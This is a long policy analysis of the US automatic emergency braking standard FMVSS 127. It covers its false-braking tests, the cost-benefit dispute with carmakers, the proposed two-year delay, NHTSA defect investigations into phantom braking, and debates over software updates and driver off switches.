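FMVSS 127 has only two tests for wrongful braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat in its lane, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives down an empty lane between two dummy vehicles parked 4.5 metres apart in the lanes on either side. The tester releases the accelerator when the collision warning sounds or when the car is 2.1 seconds away, whichever comes first. A car fails if its AEB adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration to any braking by the driver.

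A car that brakes at just under the 0.25 g limit for two seconds loses about 18 km/h and still passes. Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, because passengers notice braking of 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA kept the tolerance because instruments cannot easily separate very light braking from wind and tyre drag, and because it thought such mild braking was unlikely to cause a crash.

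Carmakers and suppliers mostly opposed the tests. One suppliers' group pointed out that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test of this kind. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main American association, said that two scenarios could not represent real driving. NHTSA agreed that the tests were far from comprehensive but kept them as a guard against known weaknesses of earlier sensors. The tests can catch a system that reliably mistakes a plate for a car, but they cannot measure a low error rate, since a system that brakes for one plate in 100 will pass a single run 99% of the time.

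UN Regulation 152, which Europe and many other countries use, covers more of the situations in which AEB goes wrong than the American rule does. According to NHTSA, the UN tests for false reactions include a drive between stationary vehicles, much like the American test, as well as a curved road and turning manoeuvres. Nearly all the activations in Betschinske and Peters's trial happened at intersections and roundabouts. Porsche suggested that NHTSA use the UN tests. The agency agreed that bends and turns were relevant but answered that a regulation cannot test every situation. That is true, but it does not explain why NHTSA chose to test a steel plate rather than a turning car.

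The UN regulation is also more lenient about missed braking. It permits low-speed contact in tests and has a procedure for repeating them. It therefore puts less pressure on manufacturers than FMVSS 127 does to lower the intervention threshold, and it also checks for more of the errors that a low threshold causes. Without counts of wrongful stops under either regime, nobody can say which approach does less harm on the road.

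NHTSA considered two other ways to control wrongful braking. One was to make manufacturers keep documents showing that they had followed recognised engineering processes to suppress it. The other was to make cars record data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, supported recording. The Alliance, Honda and Volkswagen were among those that opposed it. Volkswagen said that judging whether a stop was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA adopted neither idea, though it said it might reconsider recording in its separate rule on crash data recorders.

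### The dispute of 2024

The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen then petitioned NHTSA to reconsider. They argued that a car that must never touch the target has to brake earlier and on weaker evidence, so it will brake needlessly more often, and drivers behind will run into it. The Alliance's simulations indicated that in one hidden-pedestrian test the car has 0.35 seconds to respond, less time than a driver behind it would need to react. Toyota said engineers can design for bends and parked cars but cannot make a system predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often change course themselves to avoid a collision. The Alliance complained that NHTSA "should have attempted to quantify this risk".

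NHTSA (2024) rejected these arguments in November. It said the companies had offered no data on how much more often compliant cars would brake wrongly, and that it knew of no source for such data. In its cost-benefit analysis, the agency had assumed that compliant cars would brake wrongly as often as existing cars, so it counted no added cost from wrongful braking. It conceded that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefits, but it thought extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to close the gap, since the benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs. It would use recalls to deal with cars that did brake wrongly.

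NHTSA was right that the simulations did not prove the Alliance's case. They showed why a wrongful stop might end in a collision, but not that wrongful stops would become more common. The agency also had a reasonable answer to Honda's warning that cars would brake for a vehicle parked on the outside of a bend. A system that detects the shape of the road can avoid much of this braking. Toyota's point about intentions is harder to answer, since better sensors would not help.

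The weak part of NHTSA's reply is its assumption that the rate of wrongful braking will not change. The agency expects FMVSS 127 to save lives because compliant cars will brake when existing cars brake too late or not at all. If the brakes behave differently enough to prevent hundreds of deaths, they may well behave differently in harmless situations too. Better sensors could offset this, but NHTSA assumes in its cost estimate that 95% of vehicles will need only new software. Software can help a car distinguish danger from harmless clutter, but nobody has shown that it will improve by just enough to keep the rate of wrongful stops constant.

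NHTSA tested six models from 2023, and one came close to meeting the whole standard. If meeting a strict standard leads to wrongful braking, owners of that model should experience more of it than owners of the other five. Neither NHTSA nor the petitioners offered this comparison, which could have provided some evidence.

### How much extra harm would cancel the benefit?

NHTSA's figures can be used to estimate how much additional wrongful braking the standard could cause before it did more harm than good. NHTSA estimates that FMVSS 127 will prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries over the lifetime of one model year of vehicles. It values a death at $11.9 million and a moderate injury at about $500,000, for a total of $9.19 billion. Because these benefits arrive over many years, it discounts them to $7.61 billion at 3% a year or $6.18 billion at 7%. Compliance costs $354 million, or about $23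 per vehicle, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review of the rule by Congress's audit office.

Harm from wrongful braking would also occur over the vehicles' lifetime, so discounting would reduce it in the same proportion as the benefits. The added harm would have to reach 94% to 95% of the harm prevented to cancel the net benefit. With the same mix of injuries, that would be roughly 340 deaths and 23,000 injuries for each model year.

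A count of crashes is easier to compare with the road evidence. NHTSA counts an average of 1.12 million rear-end crashes a year of the kind the standard addresses, with 394 deaths and 142,611 injuries. If those injuries are as severe, on average, as the ones the standard would prevent in rear-end crashes, each crash costs about $28,000 in deaths and injuries on NHTSA's values. At that cost, it would take about 310,000 extra crashes per model year to cancel the standard's benefit, or one for every 50 vehicles over their lifetime. Once the whole fleet complied, that would be a 28% rise in rear-end crashes.

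The PARTS mileage study's results suggest that existing systems could be raising rear strikes by roughly 3% to 8% at most, compared with having no AEB. NHTSA's conclusion about the standard as a whole is probably right, because the stricter systems would have to add several times as many crashes as existing ones plausibly cause to overturn it. The margin is smaller if wrongful stops lead to worse crashes than average, as they might on a motorway. If those crashes cost four times the average, a rise of 7% would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

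### Should contact at low speed be allowed?

The ratio of 17 to 21 compares the whole standard with existing cars, but the petitioners wanted a looser version of the standard. As with the three thresholds in the illustrative example, the relevant comparison is between the stricter version's added benefit and its added harm. NHTSA published such a figure for only one alternative.

Volkswagen and Toyota proposed letting a car pass if it touched the target at 10 km/h or less. They argued that NHTSA already accepted such contact, because AEB does not have to operate at or below that speed. NHTSA replied that the lower limit exists because AEB has trouble in tight spaces such as parking garages, and because drivers have more time to brake at low speed. Pedestrians can still be injured at speeds where AEB is not required. Even below 5 mph (8 km/h), a pedestrian who is hit has a 75% chance of a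 minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of something worse.

NHTSA calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and 1 death each year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the standard's benefit to pedestrians. Minor injuries account for about four fifths of that sum. For collisions between cars, the agency considered the low-speed data too imprecise to give an exact figure, but it was confident that allowing contact would also cause some loss.

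At $28,000 a crash, about 6,400 extra rear-end crashes would cancel out the $179.1 million. That is a rise of less than 0.6%, which the mileage study could not have detected. So the large margin for the whole standard does not apply to this part. If avoiding that last 10 km/h of contact with pedestrians made cars brake wrongly even slightly more often, the stricter version could do more harm than good.

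However, this alternative would probably have prevented few wrongful stops. At 0.7 g, a car that may touch the pedestrian at 10 km/h can start braking only 56 centimetres later than one that must stop before contact. A car doing 60 km/h covers that distance in about 0.03 seconds, which would give the software almost no new information. The concession would mostly have spared manufacturers some failed tests. NHTSA seems to have had the better argument on this point, since the petitioners gave no evidence that allowing contact at 10 km/h would reduce false positives.

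Larger concessions would make more difference. The Alliance had earlier suggested allowing pedestrian contact at up to 25 km/h in tests that start above 30 km/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h could then wait another 3.5 metres, or 0.2 seconds, before braking, but it would also hit some people much harder. MEMA, a suppliers' association, proposed requiring cars to avoid hitting other vehicles only at speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h), and just to slow down at higher speeds. Judging either proposal would require knowing the injuries it would allow and the wrongful stops it would prevent.

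NHTSA compared the net benefits of four versions of the standard. The versions differed in which collisions AEB had to prevent, but not in how completely it had to prevent them. The most demanding version added pedestrians whom a turning car might hit. It would have saved more lives than the version NHTSA adopted, but it needed extra cameras, and its net benefit was $4.18 to $5.73 billion, compared with $5.82 to $7.26 billion for the adopted version. NHTSA could include the price of the cameras in its calculation, but it had no price for additional wrongful stops and counted their cost as zero.

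### Who should bear the uncertainty?

NHTSA argued that the law does not require it to eliminate uncertainty. Courts expect an agency to acknowledge what it does not know and to rationally connect the evidence to its decision. NHTSA therefore gave more weight to benefits it could demonstrate than to harms the companies described but could not demonstrate.

This approach makes good practical sense because if an unmeasured harm were enough to stop a safety rule, companies could block rules by pointing to harms that only they can measure. Carmakers know far more than NHTSA about how their systems behave, because they run the test fleets and write the software. The Alliance's complaint is also awkward because it blamed NHTSA for not quantifying wrongful braking after opposing the recording requirement that would have helped to do so.

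On the other hand, NHTSA chose to impose the standard, and it too had rejected the recording requirement. Some of the people at risk, such as motorcyclists, took no part in the choice. A regulator that counts an unknown harm as zero also has little reason to measure it.

It seems fair to expect carmakers to supply the data and NHTSA to use a realistic range of estimates until they do. For example, the agency could have assumed that the standard would increase rear-end crashes by 5%. At $28,000 each, those crashes would have cancelled about 17% of the benefit. The standard would still have been clearly worthwhile, and the companies would have had a specific number to dispute.

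NHTSA could also have budgeted for better detection. It assumes that 5% of vehicles will need an additional radar, at a total cost of $72 million, or about $93 per radar. If every vehicle needed one more sensor at that price, the standard's annual cost would rise to about $1.7 billion, and the net benefit would still be about $4.5 billion even at the 7% discount rate. Extra sensors don't guarantee fewer wrongful stops, but the estimated benefits would easily cover their cost.

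### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called NHTSA's reply "a disastrous decision". On 17 January 2025 the association challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington. Three days later, the incoming Trump administration ordered a review of pending rules (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In February the Department of Transportation asked the court to put the case on hold, and the court agreed. It was still on hold in April 2026, and the court had not ruled on whether NHTSA had dealt lawfully with the unknown harm.

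On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the notice of proposed rulemaking appears in the Federal Register. The headline of NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the delay is settled, but Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, correctly reported it as a proposal.

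The changes NHTSA announced would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a way to check that cars detect AEB malfunctions. They would not remove the no-contact requirement. But the agency is asking for comments and data on whether the standard is practicable, false-positive braking, and the dangers of unexpected braking, so it may be open to larger changes.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, the agency had been much more optimistic. One of the six 2023 models it tested had avoided contact in every pedestrian test and in all but the hardest test with a vehicle ahead, where it avoided contact in two of five runs. NHTSA noted that this model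 cost less than the average car. It also cited IIHS tests with a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, in which 10% of 2023 models and 56% of 2024 models avoided contact on every run.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. In 2024 NHTSA found that manufacturers could comply by 2029, not that their cars already did, and the law allows it to set standards that force companies to develop new technology. One model that nearly passed was still weak evidence that every manufacturer could pass every run. The 2025 models are also weak evidence that manufacturers couldn't do so by 2029, because they had largely designed those cars before NHTSA issued the standard, and the agency argued in 2024 that manufacturers design cars to meet whatever threshold applies. The results show that progress did not come early, but they don't show what companies could achieve by 2029 if they had to.

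Safety groups oppose the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls the delay unnecessary and says NHTSA should not weaken the standard. She points out that the industry had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. Many of those systems meet only the much easier voluntary pledge of 2016, however, which weakens her second point. Chase also finds it odd that the Department of Transportation is speeding up approval of self-driving vehicles, which depend on automatic braking, while giving manufacturers more time to get it right in ordinary cars.

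By NHTSA's estimates, postponing the standard for two model years could lead to up to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries over those vehicles' lifetimes. The actual increase would be smaller because some manufacturers will comply early as they redesign their cars. A delay could also prevent some harm if companies used it to make their systems more accurate. But NHTSA had already extended the proposed lead time from three or four years to five in 2024, partly so that manufacturers could minimise false activations.

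The request for data could be more useful than the extra time, depending on who replies. Companies that want a looser standard have a reason to submit evidence of wrongful braking, while those with accurate systems gain little by revealing how they built them. NHTSA could get better evidence from cars that run the stricter software without letting it control the brakes, and record when it would have braked.

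Such a trial need not be large. If one wrongful stop in 1,000 caused a crash of average cost, the standard would lose its net benefit at about 20 extra wrongful stops per vehicle, or one every 10,000 miles over a 200,000-mile life. At that rate, a million miles of driving would produce about 100 extra wrongful stops, and a thousand ordinary cars together cover that distance in about a month.

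## When does braking for no reason count as a safety defect?

When carmakers warned that FMVSS 127 would cause more wrongful braking, NHTSA replied that it could deal with the problem through its defect authority, which lets it investigate vehicles already on the road and require a recall if they pose an unreasonable safety risk. A car can pass every federal test, including those in FMVSS 127, and still have a defect. Since 2019 NHTSA has investigated at least seven groups of vehicles for braking without an apparent reason. These cases give some idea of how much wrongful braking it will tolerate.

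### From complaint to recall

An investigation usually starts with owners' complaints to NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, but outsiders can also petition for one. In March 2019 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the agency to look into emergency braking in the Nissan Rogue. The agency granted the petition and opened a preliminary evaluation (NHTSA, *False Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2019).

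At this stage investigators ask the manufacturer for the complaints and crash reports it has received, and for its explanation. Manufacturers often know of many more incidents than the agency does. For example, NHTSA had 129 complaints about the Rogue, while Nissan had 750. The agency also asked Nissan which cars had already received a service fix for false braking, which would help investigators see whether the fix worked.

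If the evidence looks serious, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. Investigators then examine the vehicles instead of relying on complaints and accident data, as TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* explains. The agency must take this step before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024). A manufacturer can also start a recall itself at any time. Whoever starts the recall, the manufacturer must tell NHTSA and the owners about the defect and repair it for free. Hyundai recalled about 421,000 vehicles in 2026 over unexpected braking.

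Otherwise NHTSA closes the case, which does not clear the vehicle. For example, EVMagz reports that the agency closed its investigation of 6,971 Fisker Ocean SUVs because the bankrupt manufacturer had supplied no further information. The agency added that closing the investigation did not mean it had found the cars free of defects.

No law sets the number of crashes or complaints that makes a risk unreasonable. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if a part fails in normal use in more than a trivial number of cases. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk, which NHTSA judges "in light of all of the facts and circumstances".

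A braking system can prevent far more crashes than it causes and still have a defect. NHTSA's largest investigation of wrongful braking covers about 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords, with 47 reported crashes. Suppose automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents 0.11 crashes per million miles in these cars, as the PARTS mileage study suggests for small SUVs and pickups, and each car covers 12,000 miles a year. AEB would prevent nearly 4,000 crashes a year. Even if owners reported only one wrongful-braking crash in 20, the total would be 940 over several years.

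Disabling automatic emergency braking (AEB) would therefore be a terrible remedy. But the existing risk should be compared with the risk of the same car after a feasible repair, not of a car without AEB. If new software could prevent most wrongful stops and keep nearly all the helpful ones, it would be hard to call the existing risk reasonable.

### Six investigations compared

The table covers the six larger cases. NHTSA counts each vehicle once, no matter how many reports there are about it. The Rogue figures date from the start of its investigation and the Tesla figures from the end of theirs, so comparisons between them are only rough.

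| Vehicles | Number covered | Vehicles with reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes | Crashes per 100,000 vehicles | Reports of injury | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 37.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Nissan Rogue | 553,860 | 843 | 1.5 | 14 | 2.5 | 5 | Preliminary evaluation, September 2019 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 1.0 | 47 | 1.6 | 93 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
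| Volkswagen Atlas | 156,376 | 264 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.3 | 8 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 | 1.0 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 | 9.6 | 13 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) opened the Tesla case, when the agency had 354 complaints about a group of an estimated 416,000 cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at motorway speed within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Investigators found that some of the data was consistent with Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. They identified no collisions.

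NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June, describes a fault that occurred only when the driver was using cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems. The agency treats this fault as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB), so the outcome is evidence of how NHTSA judges needless braking, but not of how well Tesla's AEB works. The agency announced the closure on 2 July, citing the low hazard to drivers and a large drop in incidents (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

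The Daimler case concerns Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Daimler told investigators that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. However, NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 24 crash reports. It also lists one report involving a fatality but gives the number of deaths as zero, without explaining the difference.

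NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened the larger Honda investigation with 278 complaints and six crashes among 1.7 million cars. By April 2024 NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints directly, 31 of them alleging a crash, and it extended the investigation to newer model years. Some of the increase comes from covering more cars, and publicity probably encouraged more owners to complain.

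For the Insight and Passport, the summary table in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists three injury incidents with eight people hurt, but the text mentions only two reports of injury.

Nissan's injury reports for the Rogue involved only soft-tissue injuries, such as whiplash and bruising. Listings of NHTSA investigations still show the case as pending more than seven years after it opened.

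### What seems to move the agency

NHTSA publishes no formula for these decisions, but the number of complaints evidently does not settle them. The Teslas had more than 20 times as many reports per vehicle as any other group, yet the Tesla case is the one the agency closed for low hazard. At the crash rate in the Daimler reports, the Tesla reports would have included about 1,800 crashes, and even at the much lower rate for the Insight and Passport, they would have included about 160. Tesla owners may have reported milder events, or reported them more readily, but the fact that no collision was identified among 25,900 cars is still good evidence that the typical event was not very dangerous.

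The severity and length of the braking also seem to have mattered. NHTSA concluded that the Teslas' braking did not close the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision. Whether it would depends on how closely the other driver is following. A car that loses 20 mph steadily over three seconds ends up 13 metres closer to a vehicle that keeps its speed. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind starts with a gap of 31 metres and still has two seconds to respond after the braking ends. A driver half a second behind would be about two metres from the Tesla's bumper at that point.

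Typical severity cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to Daimler, its trucks usually lost less speed than the Teslas did, yet they had far more reported crashes. The rare hard stops probably caused most of the harm. Investigators can learn little about these stops from a manufacturer's description of the "vast majority" of activations, and would need the full distribution of speed losses to judge them.

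Software updates appear to have helped Tesla. Those it released in February and March 2022 changed the parts of the software behind unexpected deceleration. NHTSA counted 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints can also fall because publicity fades, and the agency noted that they had risen around events such as an earlier recall and the opening of the investigation. But the large decline and the lack of crashes left investigators with little reason to continue.

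NHTSA seems less persuaded by the argument that owners misunderstand their cars. Honda and Volkswagen said that some customers might not have understood the system and its limitations. But many owners complained that dealers had told them the braking was normal, and the agency upgraded all three investigations. If the braking was normal for those cars, that helps the manufacturer only if the normal behaviour is reasonably safe.

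The Rogue does not fit this account well. It had more reported crashes per vehicle than the two groups of Hondas or the Atlas, but NHTSA's listings show no upgrade for it. Nissan had already offered owners a repair, and the agency said it would assess whether that repair was suitable, which may explain part of the difference. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a fix from that of crash counts or of changes in the agency's priorities over seven years.

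### A side effect or a failure of design?

In 2024 the Alliance argued that it was "not sufficient, or fair" to leave wrongful braking under FMVSS 127 to recalls. It compared the problem to early air bags, which inflated forcefully enough to injure people in the car. NHTSA dealt with that danger by changing its air-bag standard, and said the new requirements did not make older cars defective. The Alliance said more sensitive brakes would likewise cause wrongful stops as a side effect of meeting FMVSS 127.

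NHTSA rejected the comparison with early air bags. Those air bags inflated with a fixed force and could not open as fast as the standard required without risking injury, but FMVSS 127 never requires a car to brake for no reason. The agency thought wrongful braking was more like the rupture of an air-bag inflator, which throws debris at the occupants. The air-bag standard places heavy demands on inflators, but a rupture is still an engineering failure. The law requires manufacturers to remedy unreasonable risks whatever their origin, so a manufacturer cannot avoid a recall by showing that it meant well.

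The agency also argued that cars brake wrongly in too many different situations for a fixed set of tests to cover, whereas investigators can examine how a particular model behaves on real roads. It added that manufacturers had already recalled cars because unexpected AEB activation might cause a rear-end collision, and that the Alliance had not shown that engineers would be unable to correct such errors once they were found.

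Neither comparison fits very well. An inflator that ruptures has malfunctioned, and a manufacturer can reasonably aim to prevent all ruptures. But a car that brakes for one harmless steel plate in 10,000 may be working as well as its sensors allow. The Alliance is right that a demanding standard can lead to more such stops as a side effect. But better sensors and software reduce both wrongful stops and failures to brake when needed, so the braking standard does not determine the number of wrongful stops in the way the air bag standard determined the force of early air bags.

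NHTSA said it believed false positives would not occur in well-designed systems, but acknowledged that they do occur in current ones. The agency does not use the first statement as its legal test for a defect, since it closed the Tesla case without a recall. Under that test, every wrongful stop would be evidence of a defect.

A better test would compare systems that prevent about the same number of crashes. If one system brakes wrongly much more often than the others, its manufacturer could have done better, and a recall is fair. If they all brake wrongly about equally often, the cause is more likely to be the standard or the state of the technology, and recalling one company's cars would do little to fix a problem they all share.

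NHTSA already makes part of this comparison. In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), investigators found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model's rate was similar to the others'. They therefore limited the engineering analysis to the 2019 model, for which NHTSA listed 187 vehicles with reports and one crash. Comparing models from the same company can identify an unusually bad one, but it would miss a fault shared by all of the company's cars.

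The Daimler trucks offer a stronger comparison because some have a different supplier's braking system. Three versions of the Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard system had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. Trucks of this kind can therefore be built to brake wrongly less often.

That does not prove that OnGuard is the better design. Wabco may have chosen a higher threshold for braking, in which case its trucks would also miss more emergencies. Investigators can settle this by comparing how often trucks with each system run into the vehicle ahead. If the rates are about equal, Daimler will find it hard to argue that its wrongful stops are necessary for safety.

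Carmakers can fairly complain that although FMVSS 127 sets out which collisions a car must avoid on the test track, they cannot look up how many wrongful stops would lead to a recall. A manufacturer that lowers its braking threshold to pass the tests learns whether it has gone too far only after drivers have been frightened or hurt. NHTSA could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the rates of wrongful stops, per mile driven and by severity, at which it has upgraded or closed cases.

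Investigations are also slow. NHTSA took 29 months to upgrade the Daimler case and 52 months to close the Tesla one. If a model brakes dangerously often, many owners will drive it for years before the agency decides. Recalls can correct a bad design, but this delay makes them a poor substitute for testing it before sale.

### The French inquiry

France is investigating phantom braking through market surveillance, in which a government service checks products already on sale. Its vehicle service, the SSMVM, began technical work in August 2025 and has collected drivers' accounts through a public questionnaire. Prosecutors declined to commission a technical appraisal of Ms Peyrache's car, but an appraisal of one car might not have found an intermittent fault. The SSMVM can look for patterns across many cars.

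Engineers can use the answers to the questionnaire to decide which models, speeds and road layouts to test. The service can then drive those models on similar roads and record what the sensors detect. Like complaints, the answers cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

European carmakers need government approval for a model before they sell it, whereas American ones certify their own cars. But even after approval, national authorities can require a manufacturer under EU law to fix vehicles that pose a serious risk, even if they conform to the approved design. A car that passed every false-reaction test in UN Regulation 152 could therefore still need a repair.

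### Software updates without a recall

Manufacturers can change how a car brakes without declaring a defect. Before NHTSA opened its investigation of the Rogue, Nissan issued a technical bulletin, two "Quality Actions" and a "Customer Service Initiative". The Center for Auto Safety objected that the remedy was available only during the basic warranty period and that Nissan treated a safety problem as a performance issue.

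Honda did something similar in 2026, telling dealers in a bulletin dated 24 July that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in some 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs (American Honda, *Product Update*, 2026). Dealers were to install new emergency-braking software, which would take about 20 minutes. Erik Blank (2026), who manages Honda's campaigns and recalls, wrote in a notice to dealers that the company expected to start informing owners in late August.

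A week later American Honda replaced the bulletin with one that no longer mentioned programming issues or unexpected deceleration. Honda wrote instead that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when the car slows down, or by how much. It also said the software covered adaptive cruise control and a system that helps keep the car on the road. The program numbers were the same in both versions, so Honda seems to have changed the description but not the software.

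Both descriptions may be accurate, since a car that brakes less often for no reason is also more pleasant to drive. But an owner who reads about unexpected braking has a much stronger reason to visit a dealer than one who reads about driver experience. The first description also raises the question of why Honda did not recall the cars, whose models NHTSA was already investigating. Neither bulletin mentions that investigation. The update covers the same models and years as a class action in which a jury found for Honda, according to the Miami Herald. It does not cover the 2021–2022 Accords and 2020–2022 CR-Vs, which NHTSA added to its investigation in 2024.

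There is a good argument for letting companies improve their software without a recall. Tesla released its updates within weeks of the start of NHTSA's investigation, more than four years before the agency closed it. If every improvement counted as an admission that the old software was defective, companies might delay or avoid them. Owners might also ignore recall notices if they received one for every small change.

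A recall gives the regulator, NHTSA, a specific claim to check. In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, filed a recall because its vehicles might pass stopped school buses. It reported that a software update had fixed all the affected vehicles by 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo's fault was a failure to stop, but investigators could check a remedy for wrongful braking in the same way. If a company describes an update only as an improvement to the driving experience, it is much harder to say what would count as failure.

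Checking a fix matters because a manufacturer can reduce wrongful stops by raising the threshold for braking. Complaints will fall, but the car will also fail to brake in more emergencies. Honda's second bulletin mentions changes to when the car slows down, but owners can't tell from it whether the car will now brake later in a real emergency.

When an update changes when a car brakes by itself, NHTSA could ask the manufacturer to report how often the car brakes for no reason and how often it fails to brake when needed, both before and after the update. This could apply whether or not the manufacturer calls the update a recall. Companies could estimate both rates by running the old and new software on the same recorded drives and simulated emergencies. They could then release a useful update immediately, and the agency could see how much emergency braking drivers had lost as wrongful stops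 fell.

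## Should the driver be able to switch the system off?

An investigation can take years, and in the meantime the owner has to drive a car that brakes for no reason. The owner may be able to override the brakes each time or turn AEB off before driving. Turning it off removes its protection for the whole trip, including in any emergency the driver fails to notice, rather than for a few seconds during one stop.

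### Overruling a stop that has begun

Under UN Regulation 152, the driver can take control from automatic emergency braking (AEB) at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator sharply to the floor (a "kick-down"). Just resting a foot on the accelerator should not cancel a stop that the driver needs.

The requirements of FMVSS 127, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, don't give drivers a right to overrule the system. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning, unless cruise control is on, and steers as little as possible. Nobody checks whether pressing the accelerator would release the brakes, so manufacturers can make overruling the system as easy or as hard as they like.

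Overruling the system works best when the braking is mild, as it was for the Tesla drivers who cancelled it with the accelerator. A hard stop leaves much less time. In the FMVSS 127 test of how AEB adds to a driver's own braking, a robot presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, presumably to imitate a driver's reaction. In one second, a car braking at 7.5 m/s² slows by 27 km/h. The driver also has to realise that the road is clear and then press the accelerator, the opposite of what most people do in an emergency. Pilots train for system malfunctions, but few drivers have practised overruling automatic braking.

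### The American ban and the UN switch

FMVSS 127 will forbid manufacturers from fitting a control that puts AEB into a mode that doesn't meet the standard. NHTSA describes this as a ban on controls whose sole purpose is to deactivate AEB, but the wording also seems to cover a sensitivity setting that makes the car brake too late to pass the tests.

The rule has several exceptions. Police vehicles may have a secure off switch. AEB may also switch off when the driver selects low-range four-wheel drive or "tow mode", or turns on another system that interferes with it. After most of these, AEB must turn back on when the driver next starts the car. Drivers still have some room to evade the rule, since the text does not require a trailer to be attached before they select tow mode.

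A manufacturer may also program the car to reduce or shut off AEB when it detects a malfunction, such as a sensor that seems faulty, as long as a warning light comes on. A driver who has noticed the same fault cannot deactivate AEB.

UN Regulation 152 permits a manual off switch. The petitioners who wanted one in America proposed a multi-step procedure so that nobody would turn AEB off by accident. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, describes a similar UN proposal from 2026 for cars in which turning off stability control also turns off AEB. The driver would have to take at least two deliberate actions.

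### The carmakers' cases for a switch

The Alliance and Volkswagen gave NHTSA a list of situations where they thought AEB could be inappropriate or dangerous. Drivers on a racetrack pass close to other cars at speed, and off-road drivers steer around obstacles. Support cars in cycling races travel among the riders, and cars in parades move close to crowds. A kayak or ski rack that overhangs the windscreen might confuse the sensors. Some roads have structures that trigger false braking.

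NHTSA rejected the request. It replied that a well-designed system can detect a roof load and switch itself off, and that the exception for interfering systems is broad enough to help some of the track and off-road vehicles. The agency added that a manufacturer can sell a pure racing car that is not for public roads, but a car designed for public roads must meet the standard even if its owner sometimes races it.

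Some of the carmakers' examples are weak. AEB does not have to work at or below 10 km/h, so manufacturers can already leave it off at the speed of a slow parade. An overhanging kayak moves with the car, so its closing speed is zero and software that calculates time to collision should not brake for it. The kayak may still block the camera's view. Cycling support cars are a better example, but there are few of them, and a special exemption like the one for the police would cover them.

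Roads that trigger false braking are the strongest case for letting drivers switch the system off, because they affect ordinary drivers. Someone whose car brakes under the same gantry every morning knows that the braking is a mistake. NHTSA's reply to the petitions did not discuss this case, and its general answer was that good systems will detect when to deactivate themselves. That is not much help here, because a system that mistakes a gantry for a lorry does not detect that anything is wrong. Toyota made a related point about leaving AEB on when a sensor is misaligned.

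### What Volkswagen's data can show

Volkswagen had evidence of how often people in Europe use an off switch, from more than 30,000 cars that complied with UN Regulation 152 and had made over 12 million trips. Drivers had switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars and, according to the petitioners, on less than 0.005% of trips. The petitioners concluded that a switch would reduce safety very little.

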